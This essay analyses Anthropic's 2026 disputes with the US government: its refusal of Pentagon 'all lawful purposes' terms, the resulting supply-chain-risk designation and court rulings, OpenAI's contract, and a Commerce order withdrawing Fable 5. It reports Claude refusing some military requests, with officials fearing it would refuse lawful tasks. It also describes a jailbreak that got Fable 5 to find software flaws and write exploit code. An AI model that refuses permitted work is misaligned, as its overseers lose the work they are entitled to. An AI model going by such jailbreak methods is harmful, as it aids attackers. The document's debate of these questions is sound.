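The Pentagon's first main argument was that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Its second was that it couldn't rely on Claude. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an account of the court record by the conservative site PJ Media, describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Officials worried that Claude might also refuse a lawful task during an operation.

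These arguments are somewhat inconsistent. If the restrictions only repeated existing law, they could not stop a lawful mission. The Pentagon's best reply is that people will disagree about what the law allows, and that the government, not a supplier, should decide doubtful cases.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand. OpenAI reached its agreement the day after Amodei's refusal, and set out the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it has ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. To maintain these limits, it relies partly on providing the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own filters, and on keeping OpenAI staff with security clearances involved. OpenAI argues that an autonomous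 weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which this arrangement doesn't allow.

The contract's wording is weaker than that list suggests. Its ban on using the models to direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon couldn't get around it by loosening its policy later.

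That does not address Amodei's complaint about surveillance, because he was worried about what the law already allowed. But on 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that does address it by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

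By March, OpenAI had apparently obtained much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance. The Decoder observed that everyone was trying to work out why the Pentagon had accepted these limits from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. OpenAI said it didn't know. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's restrictions applied regardless of what the law allowed, while OpenAI's contract mostly refers to the law. Another is that by then the Pentagon wanted an agreement with some company.

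### The designation and the courts

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that Anthropic had received a letter on 4 March naming it a supply-chain risk. He promised that the company would challenge the designation in court and meanwhile supply Claude to the military at nominal cost, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message, which he had written within hours of the government's first announcements.

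The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the designation it challenged there from the one it challenged in California, where it had already won a temporary block.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation | |
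| 8 April | | Judges refuse to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules the designation unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the other designation by two to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The statute in the case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

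The statute in the Washington case is broader and covers anyone who could manipulate how a product works. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the case depended on its conduct rather than its motives. It also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the contract terms.

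Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". This seems right in ordinary language, since a supplier who announces what its product won't do isn't manipulating anyone. But the majority's reading has some basis in the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment. Still, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

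The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unlimited power over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, as it had in three major cases since 2018.

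### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending against cyberattacks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

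Anthropic announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and said it disagreed. The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards, but thought the example it had seen was minor. It argued that if governments recalled models for flaws this small, no company could launch a new model.

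Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

In its June statement, the company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce order met few of these conditions. The government had not published a standard for judging jailbreaks, the order applied to one company, and the letter did not explain what Anthropic had to fix. But officials who believe a model could help attackers that evening can't wait for a hearing. A good statute would probably let them act at once but require them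 to give reasons within days.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. In a letter quoted in Fortune (2026), he credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. It had made four promises as well:

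- to give the government earlier access to important new models, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic did not say whether the government had required any of these measures, some of which continued work already under way. It still thought the original finding was minor, and it called for binding rules that applied equally to every frontier developer.

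### Comparing the two demands

| | The Pentagon's terms | The Commerce order |
|---|---|---|
| What refusal risked | Losing the contract, the supply-chain label, and a forced removal of safeguards | Legal penalties |
| What Anthropic had to do | Let the military use Claude for anything lawful | Stop foreign nationals from using two models |
| Who would bear the cost | Mainly people the military might watch or attack | Mainly Anthropic and its customers |
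| Whether anyone could undo it | The contract, perhaps, but not a death | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Form of the demand | Contract terms | Legal order |
| Whether yielding invited more | The terms already covered every future lawful use | The order covered two models but set a precedent |
| Whether Anthropic could still object | Yes, but Lin found that the government punished it for this | Yes |

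Whether the Pentagon was making a threat depends on the baseline it is judged against. When it proposed to end the contract, it was acting like any customer who wants better terms, and Amodei accepted that it could choose its suppliers. The supply-chain label is different because it also stops other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. On Wertheimer's account, this was a threat if the government had no right to impose the label. The two courts disagree about whether it had that right because they were applying different laws.

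OpenAI had less to lose than Anthropic. It had held back from classified work because it thought its safeguards weren't ready, so the Pentagon was offering it new business on terms that Anthropic would be punished for refusing. As with the radio licence, terms that threaten a firm already in the market can be an offer to a newcomer.

Neither demand clearly threatened Anthropic's survival. In April, CGTN (2026) reported that Anthropic executives estimated the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage. But Amodei had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. A $5 billion loss would be about 0.5 per cent of that valuation. In terms of the survival inequality, Anthropic had a good chance of surviving a refusal, so it could base its decision mainly on what compliance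 would require.

Others were watching, as they were when Athens besieged Melos, so the Pentagon had a reason to carry out its threat even after Amodei refused. Lin inferred that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", but the Pentagon maintained that it was protecting military operations.

### Whether the choices are consistent

The two decisions fit a fairly simple principle. Anthropic will obey a legal order that mainly burdens itself and its customers, while objecting to it, but it won't promise to help with something it considers a serious wrong. Its response to the designation also fits, since it sued but did not try to evade the ruling. It protested by refusing openly in February, suing in March, and complying while objecting publicly in June.

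The hardest case for this principle, a legal order to do what a company thinks is wrong, remains untested. Anthropic would have faced one if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. Amodei's statement that he could not "in good conscience" agree suggests he would have resisted, but he was responding to a request, not an order.

A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic refused when the government couldn't force it to comply and complied when the government could. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the order changed Anthropic's actions but not its view of the danger. But a company that respects the law would also treat an order differently from a request. We could tell which explanation is right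 only if Anthropic received an order that it disliked and could safely ignore.

Bove also suggests that Anthropic had a commercial motive for cooperating with the government after the order. The company had just filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and investors might not want shares in a company whose models the government could switch off. A commercial motive could also explain the February refusal, since it made Claude more popular. These motives are inferred from what the company stood to gain. Its stated reasons were conscience and reliability in February and a legal obligation in June, and these could be sincere even if they were also convenient.

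### The case against refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's critics make a serious argument that a private company shouldn't decide how the military uses AI. Voters can't remove Amodei as they could a government that misused AI. If each supplier could choose which lawful missions to support, companies would have a say in military policy that nobody gave them. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in November, citing Anthropic's own warnings about how dangerous frontier AI could be. Leaving a technology's military use to a private firm seems stranger the more powerful the technology is.

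This argument is stronger against a company that breaks a law than against one that declines a sale. Congress had not required anyone to supply AI for surveillance. Waldron's reasons for deferring to a democratic vote would apply if it had, but a citizen can accept the result of a vote without taking every job the winners offer. Anthropic was also in a good position to judge the reliability of its own models, though it had no special expertise in surveillance policy.

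Critics can also argue that the refusal achieved little. The Pentagon had rival suppliers within days, so it would get AI anyway, just as the laboratory that offered George a job could have hired someone else. OpenAI's contract suggests that Anthropic might have obtained most of what it wanted by accepting the phrase "all lawful purposes" and then negotiating the details. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to do it. If that is true, Anthropic gave up its influence inside the military to prevent something that was unlikely to happen.

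But a supplier that can learn the Pentagon's plans only by asking has good reason to want the limit in writing. OpenAI thought a written limit was worth having, since it went back for clearer wording within days. It published its contract details while users were switching to Claude, and the dispute may have helped it get the extra clause. If so, Anthropic's refusal protected some of the people it was worried about, even though Anthropic lost the contract. OpenAI describes the clause only as a clarification of what both sides already intended.

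I think Amodei's refusal was reasonable given what he knew on 26 February. He could not rely on terms that the Pentagon had not yet agreed with anyone. The case against him would be much stronger if the Pentagon had already offered Anthropic the terms it gave OpenAI on 2 March.

### The case against obeying the Commerce Department

If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, it took a model away from a very large number of users for no good reason, including some who were defending computer systems. By giving in so quickly, it may also have taught officials that they can get a leading model withdrawn by sending an unexplained letter on a Friday evening. It could have complied and gone to court, as it did over the supply-chain label, and a ruling might have limited what the government could demand next time. Instead it relied on talks, which ended with promises of closer cooperation.

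But a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 19 days. Anthropic also had to consider that it might be wrong. Suppose it saw only a one in twenty chance that Fable 5 was as dangerous as the government feared. Complying was still better if leaving a dangerous model online would do more than nineteen times as much harm as switching off a safe one. A serious cyberattack could easily be that much worse than a few weeks without a product. The case for complying is weaker if attackers could get the same help from other models, as Anthropic's later tests suggested, because switching off Fable 5 would then have prevented very little.

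One could also make the opposite criticism, that a company claiming to put safety first might have withdrawn the model when officials first asked, if Politico's report is correct. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the officials told the company. An unexplained request is weak evidence of danger, though officials may have intelligence they can't share. The transparent process Anthropic favors would not resolve every case like this.

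It is unclear whether Anthropic's compliance led to further demands. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Anthropic's promise of early access may have made such checks easier. But officials have also put pressure on OpenAI, so they may be responding to more capable models. Secret regulation also fits poorly with the transparent process Anthropic asked for, and outsiders can't tell which demands the company has resisted.

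### Other companies, other answers

In June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce order took a model away from people who were already using it, whereas this request concerned a launch, and holding back a launch usually disrupts customers less. OpenAI also had less reason to fear falling behind, because its main rival's best models were under restrictions at the time. In effect, the government had nearly bound both competitors at once, though without a common rule.

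The European Union gave companies more choice. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that signed the code had a simpler way to show that they were following the EU's AI Act, which was mandatory. Those that didn't sign had to show this by other means.

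Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code and the AI Act could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected that the copyright provisions went too far.

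These companies disagreed partly about the code's merits, but their answers also reflect how little they would risk by refusing. Meta could reject the code and still sell in Europe by complying with the Act, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do if its survival were at stake. Google complied under protest. xAI's answer shows that a company can object to one part of a demand and still accept the rest. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" made it harder for Anthropic to do this.

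The NSA's reported request concerned cryptography research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the government. VandeHei reports that the administration then asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. He could not establish whether all the labs paused.

On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They defended continued testing by arguing that other people could make the same discoveries, and that finding a weakness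 early gives defenders time to fix it. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing.

If so, they addressed the fear of theft without doing what the NSA reportedly asked. Whether this was wise depends on how China would most likely learn of the weaknesses. If its researchers would soon find them anyway, an American pause would waste time that defenders need. If they would find them much sooner by stealing American work, every new result gives them more to steal. One reason to do as the NSA asked until security is good enough is that a pause is easier to reverse than a theft. The companies' best answer is that defenders need time too. Both plan to move their own systems to safer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had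 intended.

### What happened to the companies

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, and contractors have a reason to avoid Claude while the company's designation as a supply-chain risk stands. The judges who declined to suspend the designation in April accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Yet after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and the company's $965 billion valuation came two months after the designation. OpenAI gained a contract for classified work but had to explain itself to angry users. In September both companies were preparing for potentially record-breaking IPOs, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

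So both the company that refused the Pentagon and the one that accepted seem to be doing well. Investors were mainly buying shares in a fast-growing technology, and a valuation doesn't show what Anthropic would have been worth with the contract. An app's ranking can change within weeks, while a court ruling may affect contractors for years. The harm from the Commerce order is even harder to measure, because Anthropic got its models back and its main rival was also under pressure. We could learn just as little about the code from Google's or Meta's later results in Europe, since both companies already had enormous businesses there.

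Clearer results would still not prove much. Suppose we think it equally likely that refusing demands helps companies or hurts them. Suppose also that 60 per cent of companies that refuse will prosper if refusing helps, and 40 per cent if it hurts. After seeing one company refuse and prosper, we should raise our confidence that refusing helps from 50 to 60 per cent. We would need to see eight such companies in a row to be more than 95 per cent confident. This assumes that the cases are independent and that companies don't choose which demands to refuse.

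Companies choose whether to refuse, and they are more likely to do so when they are rich, have public support, or expect to win in court. All of these would help them prosper whether or not they refused. The Pentagon's terms come closest to a fair comparison, because several developers faced a similar demand at about the same time. Even then, the companies faced different choices, because Anthropic already had a classified contract to lose and OpenAI did not.
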